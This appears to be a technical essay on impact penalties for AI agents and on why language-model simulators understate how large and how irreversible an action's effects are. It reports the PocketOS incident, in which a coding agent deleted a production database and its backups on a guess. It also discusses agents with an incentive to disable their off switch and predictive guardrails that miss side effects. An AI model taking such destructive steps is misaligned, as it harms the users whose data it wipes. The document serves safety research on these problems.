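# Why language-model simulators can understate the impact and irreversibility of an agent's actions

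## Impact penalties and simulated outcomes

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward, based on how much the agent's action changes the world or the agent's own future options. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Researchers first tested it in small grid worlds, where a program could compute exactly what each move would do. Agents built on large language models run shell commands, call cloud services and edit files, and the effects of these actions are harder to predict. To compute the penalty before such an agent acts, a designer needs a prediction of what the action will do, and another language model is an obvious candidate to supply it. But that model may describe the action working as intended and leave out the damage, which would make the penalty too low.

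On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, together with its backups, in a single call to the company's cloud provider. That is the account of the founder, Jer Crane, as reported in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, it had tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would touch only the staging environment, the company's test setup. The backups sat on the same volume as the live data. (A model's explanation of itself after the fact is weak evidence of how it reached a decision.)

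A task like "fix the credentials" does not mention customers' bookings. Losing them was a side effect, meaning a change that the action caused but the task did not call for.

A designer could try to forbid such losses one by one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, doubt that this scales, because complex environments contain too many possible disruptions and listing them all takes a great deal of human input. Their example of an agent that has to eliminate a computer virus without needlessly deleting files remains relevant. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a further reason to preserve an agent's options, which holds even when nobody knows what the designers forgot. They treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designers specify a reward, watch what the agent does,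 and correct the reward. Correction helps only if the agent has not already destroyed what the corrected goal needs. An agent that remains able to achieve many arbitrary goals will often remain able to achieve the right one.

The impact penalty discourages high-impact actions without forbidding them. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path across a room with an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. Instead, at every step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the measured impact. The designer sets β high enough that the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the reward for saving a few steps, but low enough that making the omelette is still worthwhile.

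### The baseline

Impact is measured as a difference from a baseline state, which the designer has to choose. The agent's starting state works badly as a baseline when the world changes on its own, even though it seems the natural choice. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld (a small board of squares on which a simulated agent moves) in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person. When they measured impact from the starting state, both of the penalties described below led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would change the world permanently.

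Measuring impact from a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. In the world without the agent the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. To avoid the penalty for that deviation, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

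Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid this, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it. The baseline is the state that would follow if the agent did nothing at the current step, given everything it had done before. The agent is penalized once for each action, at the moment it collects any reward for that action, and receives no penalty for doing nothing.

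An agent that schedules a deletion for midnight has changed almost nothing one second later. To capture such delayed effects, both groups use inaction rollouts, which run the world forward from the action and from the baseline, with the agent idle in both, and compare the two branches later. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues give a formula that includes all later times, with less weight on the distant ones. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this method can still miss harm when inaction would itself be harmful. If doing nothing would crash a car on a winding road, coffee spilled in the car doesn't count as a loss by comparison. A shell agent halfway through a database migration would present much the same problem.

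### Two penalties

Krakovna and colleagues build their penalty on reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y, and π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The maximum is over all policies, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra step reduces the value. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if no sequence of actions leads there. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching y under the best policy.

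A simple penalty would be 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of getting from the state s that follows the action back to the baseline state b. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so a hundred broken vases cost the same as one. The relative reachability penalty looks at every state instead:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and x is any state in S. For each x, the formula takes how much less reachable x is from s than from b, counts any gain as zero, and averages over all states.

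For example, a world might contain one file with three possible states: in place, archived and deleted. In one step, the agent can move the file into or out of the archive, or delete it from either location. If the agent does nothing, the file stays in place and, with γ = 0.9, the three states have reachability 1, 0.9 and 0.9. After a deletion, they have reachability 0, 0 and 1, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63. The penalty for archiving the file is (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.03.

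Turner and colleagues measure goals where relative reachability measures states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each one a reward function that need have nothing to do with the task, and the attainable-utility penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

In this formula s is the state in which the agent acts, a is the action, no-op is the action of doing nothing, and i runs through the auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Since the size of these numbers depends on arbitrary units, Turner and colleagues divide by a scale. When the auxiliary rewards are never negative, the scale can be the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, Σ_i Q_i(s, no-op). The agent then receives

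r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where r is the task reward and λ is the weight. An action that wrecks every auxiliary goal costs exactly λ. For a numerical case, let two goals be worth 0.8 and 0.2 after doing nothing, and 0 and 0.3 after a deletion. The penalty is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, the scale is 1.0, and with λ at 0.67, the default in their experiments, the agent loses about 0.60.

The vertical bars mean that gains are penalized as well as losses. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that expects to be shut down in a moment can protect nearly all its goals by disabling the off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this choice is independent of the rest of the design, so a designer can count only losses, or all changes, with either penalty.

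Both penalties did well in the settings they were built for. With the stepwise baseline, both avoided the sushi problem, the vase problem and the insensitivity to magnitude. The full attainable-utility agent avoided the side effect in all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, and as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals could be enough. But these results relied on perfect models of the environment, which no shell agent has. Krakovna and colleagues used one to predict the results of inaction, and Turner and colleagues gave them to their planning agents. A version of the attainable-utility agent that learned without a model needed 6,000 episodes of practice, exploring at random for the first 4,000, and still failed the off-switch test, where the effect arrives late. Nobody would let an agent learn the effects of `rm` by random trial and error on a live server.

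### An agent without a list of states

Computing the sum over x requires a list of states. A directory of 40 files, each either present or absent, has 2^40 states, more than a trillion, and relative reachability requires a reachability value for every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form is not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggest computing it over a set of representative states.

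Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, observe that the natural state of an agent built on a language model is the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies, which they call "an unbounded object". The possible states of such an agent therefore can't all be listed. To get a finite list, they have an engineer choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory or whether an irreversible call has executed, and treat each combination of answers as a state. With enough logged data, this gives a bound on the probability of harm. But someone must name in advance the facts that matter and the outcomes each call can have, and Baheri and Wei note that omitting a possible outcome breaks the guarantee. This is worthwhile for a handful of known dangers, but for side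 effects in general it brings back the listing that impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

A language-model simulator is a language model that predicts the result of a command or tool call from a description in words, without running it. Many papers call it a world model. In reinforcement learning notation, it stands in for p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic method, putting s and a into a prompt and sampling replies, but says that this "rarely works out of the box". Developers have since trained models specifically for this task. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a simulator that predicts what a Linux terminal would print after each command.

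A terminal's output may not show what changed on the disk. A successful `rm -r` normally prints nothing, so a simulator could predict its output perfectly without representing which files were deleted. An impact penalty therefore needs a simulator that describes the change of state itself.

Some simulators for web agents give only a short description of what an action would change. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe in a few words what each candidate click would change, then had a language model score the imagined result as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent executed the action with the highest average score. They used simulation because an agent cannot undo many actions on the web, such as submitting an order. The simulator in *Web Agents with World Models* likewise describes only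 the important differences between one page state and the next, and the paper's motivating example is an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. Gu and colleagues' score measures progress on the task, whereas an impact penalty needs a description of every effect the task doesn't mention, which is harder to ask for.

Some guardrails already block actions based on predictions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails in which a language model predicts whether an action will lead to a violation of safety rules, and a gate then admits the action or returns it to the agent for revision. In the paper's tests, the predictor gives a verdict (risky or not), the rules it predicts the agent will break, and a short rationale. If a designer replaces the verdict with an impact penalty, the result is a simulated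 impact score, meaning a penalty computed from a simulator's predictions instead of from the real environment.

### Computing the score

The procedure below combines the two formulas with this pattern of predicting and then gating. Nobody appears to have published a test that computes either penalty this way and checks it against real execution, so the claims below about the procedure's errors are inferred from its parts. Suppose an agent is asked to free disk space and proposes to delete a directory of old logs.

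1. Describe the current state in words: the directory listing, the free space, the services that are running.
2. Have the simulator predict the state after the deletion, and separately the state if the agent does nothing. Say it predicts that the logs are gone and there is plenty of room, against logs intact and a disk that is nearly full.
3. Take a sample of goals somebody might have later, and estimate for each the chance of achieving it from each predicted state. Finding out why a service crashed last week gets 0.1 after the deletion and 0.9 after inaction. Installing a large update gets 1.0 and 0.6. Restoring an earlier configuration gets 0.9 in both.
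4. Take the difference. Counting losses only and averaging, in the manner of relative reachability, gives 0.8/3, about 0.27. Counting all changes and dividing by the scale, in the manner of attainable utility, gives (0.8 + 0.4)/2.4 = 0.5.
5. Compare the result with a threshold, and execute the command, block it or ask a human.

The chances in step 3 serve as R with γ set to 1, and the sample of goals replaces the list of states. The threshold is cruder than the original subtraction, but an agent following instructions in English usually has no numerical task reward from which to subtract the penalty. A fixed threshold brings back the omelette problem, because it stops a destructive command even when the task is to destroy something.

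Predictions enter this calculation in three places. The prediction of the action's result supplies s in the relative reachability formula. The prediction of inaction's result supplies b. Predictions of how later attempts at each goal would go supply all the values of R, and the attainable-utility penalty depends on the same three things through its Q-values. The later attempts involve far more predicting than step 3 makes it look, because for any two different states reachability satisfies

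R(x; y) = γ max_a Σ_z p(z | x, a) R(z; y)

where z runs through the states that might come next. Every step of every attempt passes through p, the thing the simulator is guessing at. A question such as "could somebody still restore this file?" squeezes a whole chain of predicted commands into one number, and a model that takes a working backup for granted will make that number high.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list a prediction model, a default world and a measure of impact among the things any low-impact agent needs. They also hold that only predictable effects should count, since even lifting a finger eventually changes the weather. That seems right, but it means the measure is only as accurate as the predictor. Anyone who knows where the backups are can predict that an action will delete one, but if a simulator omits the deletion, the score will be the same as if the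 backup had survived.

The thesis is that language-model simulators make the penalty understate both the impact of an action and its irreversibility, because they give the intended outcome more probability than it has in reality (optimistic simulation bias) and leave real changes of state out of their predictions. An inaccurate simulator without a consistent bias would instead make the penalty too high for some commands and too low for others. Whether language models have this bias needs to be measured. Even if they do, the penalty will not necessarily be too low, because it compares the predicted result of the action with the predicted result of doing nothing, and an overly optimistic prediction for doing nothing raises the penalty.

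## How well simulators predict failures and side effects

An accuracy figure does not show the direction of a simulator's errors. To detect optimism, a researcher has to compare the simulator's accuracy on actions that failed with its accuracy on actions that succeeded. An optimistic simulator will be less accurate on the failures, because it predicts success for some of them. To detect omission, the researcher has to compare the predicted changes with the actual ones and see whether more were left out than wrongly added. Published tests seldom break down their results in either way, so some of the evidence below comes from single examples.

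In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a simulator of text games. At best, it correctly predicted 59.9% of the transitions that changed the game's state. Later tests use stronger models and different environments, so this figure is now mainly of historical interest.

### Predicted text and predicted state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 small software systems, such as one that manages mutual funds and one that checks one-time passwords. Each system keeps its whole state in a structured record, so the researchers could compare states exactly. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini made the calls, and the researchers logged the tool's reply and the state before and after each call. They then gave each tested model the complete earlier state, the call and the tool's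 source code, and asked it to predict the reply and list what was added, modified or deleted in the state.

In EnvSimBench, the model sees the code and the state, and the only relevant information hidden from it is values that arise when the code runs, such as the current time. Most errors there occur because the model fails to work out what the code does to the state. A shell simulator usually has much less information, since it sees neither the whole disk nor the source code of every program.

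Liu and colleagues report two scores. Feedback Match is the share of calls for which the predicted reply matches the real reply character for character. For Config Match, a prediction is correct only if applying the predicted changes to the earlier state gives exactly the real later state. An impact penalty compares states, so Config Match is the more relevant score.

| Model | Config Match, no change | Config Match, 1–2 changes | Config Match, 3–6 changes | Config Match, 7–12 changes | Feedback Match, all calls with changes |
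|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 75.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 72.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% | 81.7% |

The near-perfect first column is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always predicted "no change" would get all 100 of those predictions right. That program would score 25% on the whole benchmark, where the best of the seven models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored 42.3% and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 32.5%.

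DeepSeek-V3.2 also had the widest gap between text and state accuracy on the simpler calls. As the number of changes grew, it predicted the state correctly for 22%, 8.5% and 4% of calls, while its replies matched for 80%, 76.5% and 26%. The other models predicted states more accurately, but none got more than half of even the simplest group right.

The decline is uneven. No model exceeded 4% on calls with exactly five changes, yet MiniMax-M2.7 reached 50% on calls with seven. Liu and colleagues found that all the calls with seven or more changes that at least one model got right were repetitive. One such call blocks ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, so a simulator only has to write the same entry ten times. The calls that every model got wrong made several changes of different kinds. If this carries over to a shell, deleting a directory of a thousand log files should be fairly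 easy to predict, provided the simulator has the listing. A deletion that also breaks a link, stops a service and makes tonight's backup fail should be much harder to predict, and designers most need an impact penalty for actions of that kind.

Some of the subgroups with many changes contain only four to six calls, so one call can move the score by about 20 points. A larger set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12, gave similar results. The models got 53% to 81% of calls right with one change, 22% to 39% with two, 1% to 6% with five and 6% to 24% with seven.

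Letting the models reason before they answered raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 10% to 19% on the calls that changed something. The other six models' scores moved by less than three points, and no model scored above 25%.

A designer who checked only the replies would miss most of these errors. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, between 72% and 86% of the wrong state predictions for calls with three changes came with a perfectly correct reply. (Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 have low Feedback Match largely for a dull reason: they often gave the bare message without the structured wrapper that the real tool puts around it.)

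These scores show that the models predict changes inaccurately and are much more accurate when nothing changes. The models may be leaving changes out, or they may be predicting every change but getting some details wrong, so the scores don't establish a bias.

### Missing, invented and wrong values

Some of the errors would make no difference to an impact penalty. For example, a call that checks a one-time password should change five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B identified all five fields but got the time wrong by about 34 seconds, so Config Match counted the whole prediction as wrong. Among the wrong predictions for calls with three or more changes, 23% to 28% involved a field like this, whose value no simulator could know in advance. Many of those predictions may have contained other errors too, but the share of predictions good enough for computing a penalty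 must still be somewhat higher than the Config Match score.

The models also made real omissions when predicting the same call. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and GLM-5 each predicted the same three of the five changes. They left out the time of the check and, it seems, the flag that marks the user as verified. Setting that flag is the purpose of the call, so these models seem to have missed the intended outcome as well as a secondary change. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes.

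Another call, which returns a piece of borrowed equipment, has something closer to an ordinary side effect. The real tool updates four fields and also adds a record to a log. Most of the models left out the log record. GPT-5.4 got the four fields right and included the record, but made up an identifier that differed from the one the tool generated. Four models gave the equipment the same wrong status, which would be plausible in such a system but appears nowhere in the code.

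The strongest evidence of omission is for additions like that log record. When models wrongly predicted the result of a call that made three or more changes, including an addition, they left out the addition in 68% to 79% of cases. They left out modifications less often. These figures cover only wrong predictions, but the six models for which Liu and colleagues give counts got 81% to 92% of such calls wrong, so the restriction excludes few calls. For calls with five or more changes, many models predicted an empty list, although Liu and colleagues do not say how often.

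An impact penalty depends more on deletions, but there is no separate omission rate for them. Deletions may be easier to predict than additions, because the item to be deleted is already in the state the model receives, while an added record has to be worked out from the code. Modifications also change items already in that state, and the models omitted them less often. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 68% to 79% as the rate at which simulators miss deleted files.

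Simulators can also invent changes, which makes the predicted impact too high. Asked to predict the effects of a call that analyses one Japanese stock, Toyota, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the right changes for Toyota but also invented a complete analysis of Sony, which nobody had requested. Liu and colleagues give this as an example without reporting how often it happens, so the net effect of invented and missing changes is unknown. The high omission rate for additions and the empty predictions do suggest that missing changes are more common.

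On CivWorldBench, another benchmark for language-model simulators, models overestimated some effects and underestimated others. These errors are evidence that the models are inaccurate, but not that they tend to understate effects.

### Failures and invented refusals

Only 20 of the 400 calls in EnvSimBench actually failed, and all seven models correctly predicted that the state would stay the same after each of those 20. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 lost most of its Feedback Match score on these calls because of the missing wrapper, but the other six models reproduced the error message exactly in 80% to 95% of cases. This appears to be evidence against optimism in simulators, because models given the code and the state usually predicted the refusal.

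Twenty calls is a small sample, though. A simulator that wrongly predicted changes for one failing call in ten would still get all twenty right about 12% of the time. The definition of failure is a bigger limitation. Liu and colleagues count a call in this group only if it returned an error and left the state untouched. This excludes the most damaging failures, in which a call changes the state before it fails. In a shell, for example, a script can delete the old database and then crash before loading the new one.

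In one plainly optimistic prediction, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 gave the reply "Workout scheduled successfully" for a call that actually failed. Its predicted state was still right, so the wrong reply would not have affected a penalty computed from the state.

An experiment with training data produced, on a larger scale, the same split between reply accuracy and state accuracy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model only on calls that changed the state. The model then matched none of the real replies for calls that failed or changed nothing, and it tended to give success messages where the real tool gave errors or brief acknowledgements. It still got the state right for 96% of those calls. Optimistic text is therefore weak evidence of an optimistic state prediction, at least in these systems.

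EnvSimBench also reports the opposite error, in which models predict that a valid call will fail. One call submits three wildlife observations to a database, and the real tool accepts all three. The paper describes six models' predictions for this call. Four models rejected it on grounds that appear nowhere in the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 treated the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although their timestamps were about 11.6 days apart. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected valid latitudes, such as 38.75. The other two models, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, predicted success but created three records with wrong values.

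Simulators also predicted that a call marking a task as completed would fail, although the state in the prompt listed the task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2's predicted error was that the task was already completed, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's was an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7's was that the tool could not find the task.

These errors show that simulators do not always favour success. Wrongly predicting failure can still understate an action's impact, because a rejected call changes nothing. If an agent proposes to delete a directory and the simulator wrongly predicts "permission denied", it predicts the same state as if the agent had done nothing. The relative reachability and attainable-utility penalties are then both zero.

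EnvSimBench therefore provides a good deal of evidence that simulators omit the effects of actions, but little that they overestimate success. The evidence of omission mostly concerns additions, and it comes from systems much tidier than a production server.

### Terminals and software tools

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team tested simulators against recorded output from real environments. Agents running on strong models, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 in the text environments, worked through established tasks, and the team recorded what each environment returned. A simulator is given the history and the next action, and has to predict the environment's response. The benchmark, AgentWorldBench, contains 2,170 of these predictions across seven kinds of environment, with 16.3% from Linux terminals and 21.8% from software engineering tools.

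Exact matching would be hopeless for terminal output full of process numbers and timings, so another language model, GPT-5.2, acts as judge. It compares each prediction with the real output and gives a mark from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

- Format, such as whether the shell prompt looks right
- Factuality, whether the stated facts are correct
- Consistency with earlier steps
- Realism, how closely the prediction resembles real behaviour
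- Quality, meaning completeness without excess length

The team averages the five marks and rescales the result to a maximum of 100. Its own largest simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B-A17B, scored highest overall at 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Claude Opus 4.8 led on terminals alone, with 59.18.

The score of 58.71 is based on an average of the judge's marks, not the percentage of predictions that were right, so it gives little idea of how many side effects the simulator missed. Suppose an agent deletes a file, and two commands later the simulator lists the file as still present. If the judge gives 1 for Factuality and 5 for everything else, the average is 4.2 out of 5. The judge's instructions also require later output to reflect earlier deletions, so a careful judge would probably give a low mark for Consistency too, which could lower the average to 3.4. A prediction with ugly formatting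 and two unimportant mistakes could score even lower, because the average gives no special weight to an error about something irreversible.

Averaging scores across the five criteria also makes the simulators look better than their Factuality scores alone would. All three judge models tested scored Factuality lowest and Format and Consistency highest.

One rule for judging simulated terminals is reasonable for the team's purposes but poorly suited to assessing predictions of impact. The simulator has no record of what was on the machine before the session began, so the judge accepts any plausible contents for an existing directory, under instructions not to penalize "different but reasonable values". A simulator could therefore fill a directory with invented log files and still get full marks, even if the real directory contains the only copy of the customer database. Without that information,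 it can't correctly predict the impact of deleting the directory.

The judges for Android, web and desktop environments are stricter about the effect of an action. If a prediction gets the main visible effect wrong, they must give it no more than 2 for both Factuality and Quality. This rule covers only the main effect, so a prediction that gets the opened dialog right but misses a background change may still score above 2.

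A separate set of automatic checks comes closest to testing whether simulators are too optimistic. For some of these checks, the team chose actions that had really produced errors, such as deleting a file that did not exist or writing to a read-only path. A program then checked whether the simulator's output contained a suitable error or, as the paper puts it, "a plausible-looking success". The fifteen models tested passed between 50.0% and 88.7% of these checks on terminals, and between 27.4% and 65.4% on software engineering tools. GPT-5.4 did best on both, but still missed about one in nine terminal errors and about one in three errors with the software tools.

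It is hard to tell how many of those misses were predictions of success, because an output could also fail the check by containing the wrong error. The team also doesn't report how often the simulators predict errors for commands that work, so a low pass rate could reflect general inaccuracy. The team's other checks suggest that the simulators have no special problem with errors, at least on terminals, where every model was better at predicting errors than at keeping track of earlier changes, such as a file written several steps before. GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on errors and 53.7% on keeping track. This comparison is only suggestive too, because the two groups of checks may differ in difficulty.

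The error scores probably look better than they would in practice, because the team kept only errors that could be predicted from the available information. If the history contains the directory listing, a simulator can foresee that deleting a missing file will fail. It is much less likely to foresee a failure caused by a nearly full disk if the history never mentions the disk.

*False Prophets*, a paper mainly about attacks, also reports that two terminal simulators predicted exit status (the number a command returns to signal success or failure) much less accurately for runs that really failed than for runs that succeeded. This is the most direct evidence of optimism among these measurements, but it covers only exit status, which does not show what a failed command changed before it stopped.

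The terminal results support a cautious version of the claim that simulators are optimistic. Simulators miss real errors fairly often, and they appear to predict failed runs less accurately than clean ones. These findings don't show how often simulators miss harmful side effects of commands that succeed. In the PocketOS case, the deletion worked as the cloud provider had designed it to, so even a perfect prediction of success or failure would have given no warning about the backups.

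### How agents judge their own plans

Agents also predict the results of their actions while deciding what to do. The Qwen Team examined one of its agents' reasoning on terminal tasks and identified the steps where the agent explicitly predicted the terminal's output. The predictions agreed with the real output 69.9% of the time, and training the agent as a simulator raised this to 78.3%. In the team's main example, the agent was setting up a mailing list and expected that changing a routing setting would get mail delivered. The server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routing, so the change did nothing and the agent ran out of time. That prediction was optimistic, but the team does not say how many of the other wrong predictions were.

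A larger body of evidence concerns agents' estimates of how much work they have left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that require searching for information, fixing software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run and, at every step, asked the same model either to estimate a range for the resources it would still use or to declare that it could no longer complete the task. Depending on the task, the resources were tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) or money, time and storage space.

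In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more budget a task would need more often than they overestimated it. They were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and warnings became common only in the last fifth. On the search questions, three of the five models scored zero at detecting runs that would fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the exceptions, detecting failure well in the box-pushing puzzle.

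This is a consistent bias towards optimism, and its direction matters for an impact penalty because reachability depends on how many steps it would take to get something back. But the evidence is indirect, since the models in BAGEN were judging their own effort on a task, not predicting how a command would change a file system. Part of the pattern could also reflect skewed task lengths rather than optimism. If most tasks take about ten steps and a few take a hundred, a forecaster who always predicts the most likely length will be too low more often than too high. That would not explain why the models kept rating failing runs as feasible so late.

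*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies plans that go wrong without any error message. Six models each wrote complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, and a rule-based program executed the plans in a simulated kitchen. The program tracks conditions that a simple check would miss, such as contamination. In one example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the unwashed board. Every step succeeds, but the salad is contaminated and the robot cannot make it safe afterwards.

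Lu and colleagues call this a latent failure, because it doesn't stop the run or produce an error when it occurs. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of the plans contained at least one, and 20% to 45% contained one that was irreversible. Stronger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 had latent failures in 56% of its plans, the most of any model, though fewer than half of those plans contained an irreversible one. Claude Opus 4.6 had them in only 29%, but nearly all of those plans contained an irreversible one.

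A shell agent can make the same kind of mistake by moving a configuration file that a nightly backup job depends on. The move succeeds, and nothing looks wrong until somebody needs the backup. The kitchen results show that language models often write plans with side effects like this, so a simulator built on a language model could plausibly fail to predict them too.

But writing a plan is a different task from predicting what a plan will do. A model whose plan omits washing the cutting board may still answer correctly, if asked, that raw chicken contaminates it. Lu and colleagues found some support for this: when models reasoned explicitly about the state of the kitchen before each action, latent failures fell by up to 72% and irreversible ones by up to 75%. The failure rates for ordinary plans may therefore overstate how many side effects a simulator would miss if prompted about each object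 in turn. They may be a better guide to a simulator prompted only for the effects of the next command.

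## Why simulators favour the intended outcome

Simulators often leave out changes that an action makes, and they miss some real failures. Several causes could explain these errors, though the evidence for them varies. Real systems contain facts that are missing from the simulator's prompt, and real commands can change things without printing anything. Sampling at a low temperature makes unlikely outcomes rarer, as a short calculation shows. Training text or a visible goal may also bias simulators toward the intended outcome, but this is still conjecture.

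### Hidden state

Suppose an agent has to free some disk space and proposes to run a clean-up script that contains this line:

`rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR/"*`

The variable `CACHE_DIR` should hold the path of a cache directory, such as `/srv/app/cache`. The shell puts the path into the line, expands the star into a list of everything in that directory, and passes the list to `rm`. `rm` deletes every item and everything inside it, without asking for confirmation.

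If an earlier step failed to set the variable, the shell replaces it with an empty string. The line becomes `rm -rf "/"*`, and the star expands to every top-level directory on the machine. `rm` deletes everything in them that the user running the script has permission to delete.

A simulator that receives only the task and the script can't tell these two runs apart, because the line is the same in both. The variable's value is hidden state, meaning a fact about the machine that affects the outcome but doesn't appear in the prompt. The simulator has to guess it, and the obvious guess is a sensible path.

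Valve, which runs the Steam game store, shipped a line like this to its Linux users. On 14 January 2015 a user called keyvin opened a GitHub bug report with a title ending in "It deleted everything on system owned by user" (quoted in Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened*). According to Neowin's *moving the steam folder on linux*, keyvin had tried to move the Steam folder and leave a symbolic link (a pointer to the new location) in its old place. In his account, quoted in Slashdot's *Steam For Linux Bug Wipes Out All of a User's Files* (2015), Steam crashed, he restarted it, it reinstalled itself and "everything looked great". Then he found that his files were gone, including those on the 3 TB external drive that held his backups.

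Steam's script stored its folder's location in the variable `STEAMROOT` and later ran `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`. If the user had moved the folder, the variable could be empty, and the command would then start deleting from the root directory. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* adds that some of the people affected had started the script with its reset option, and that file permissions protected the operating system.

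Valve couldn't reproduce the deletion, even with the source code. TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive* reports that Valve said the bug had affected a "handful of users". Keyvin suspected that his unusual configuration had contributed to it. A simulator that read the script and predicted an ordinary clean-up would have been right on nearly every machine.

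Other facts that aren't visible in a command can also change what it deletes. If a database has a cascade rule, deleting a customer's row also deletes all of that customer's orders, and the rule is in the table definitions, not in the command. If a directory called `backup` is a symbolic link to another disk, `rm -rf backup/*` deletes the files on that disk.

But a hidden fact can also make an action less harmful than it looks. If the agent lacks permission to delete a directory and the simulator doesn't have that information, the simulator may predict a deletion that never happens, and the impact penalty will be too high. Hidden state therefore makes simulators inaccurate, but it can lead them to overstate impact as well as understate it.

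Even where the hidden fact is dangerous, a simulator can in principle handle its ignorance correctly. If h stands for the hidden facts, the right prediction is an average over what they might be:

p(s′ | prompt, a) = Σ_h p(h | prompt) · p(s′ | h, a)

Suppose the path variable is empty on one machine in a thousand. A simulator that gives the wiped disk a probability of 0.001 isn't optimistic, although its prediction will seem badly wrong to the owner of that one machine. It becomes optimistic if it gives the wiped disk a lower probability, or if the designer keeps only its most likely prediction.

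*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how simulators fill gaps in a tool's specification. A language model invented tens of thousands of software tools and then simulated their replies. The simulator was right on 82.5% of valid calls, and the paper attributes most of the errors on those calls to incomplete specifications. When a specification didn't cover a case, the simulator had to make something up.

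The simulator erred towards pessimism, inventing failures more often than successes. Of its mistakes, 58.3% were errors invented for valid calls, 31.5% had the right status but the wrong content, and only 10.0% were successes reported for calls that should have failed. These shares depend partly on how many valid calls were in the test. The accuracy figures for each kind of call imply that the simulator invented errors for roughly 11% to 18% of the valid calls and missed about 3% to 5% of the violations.

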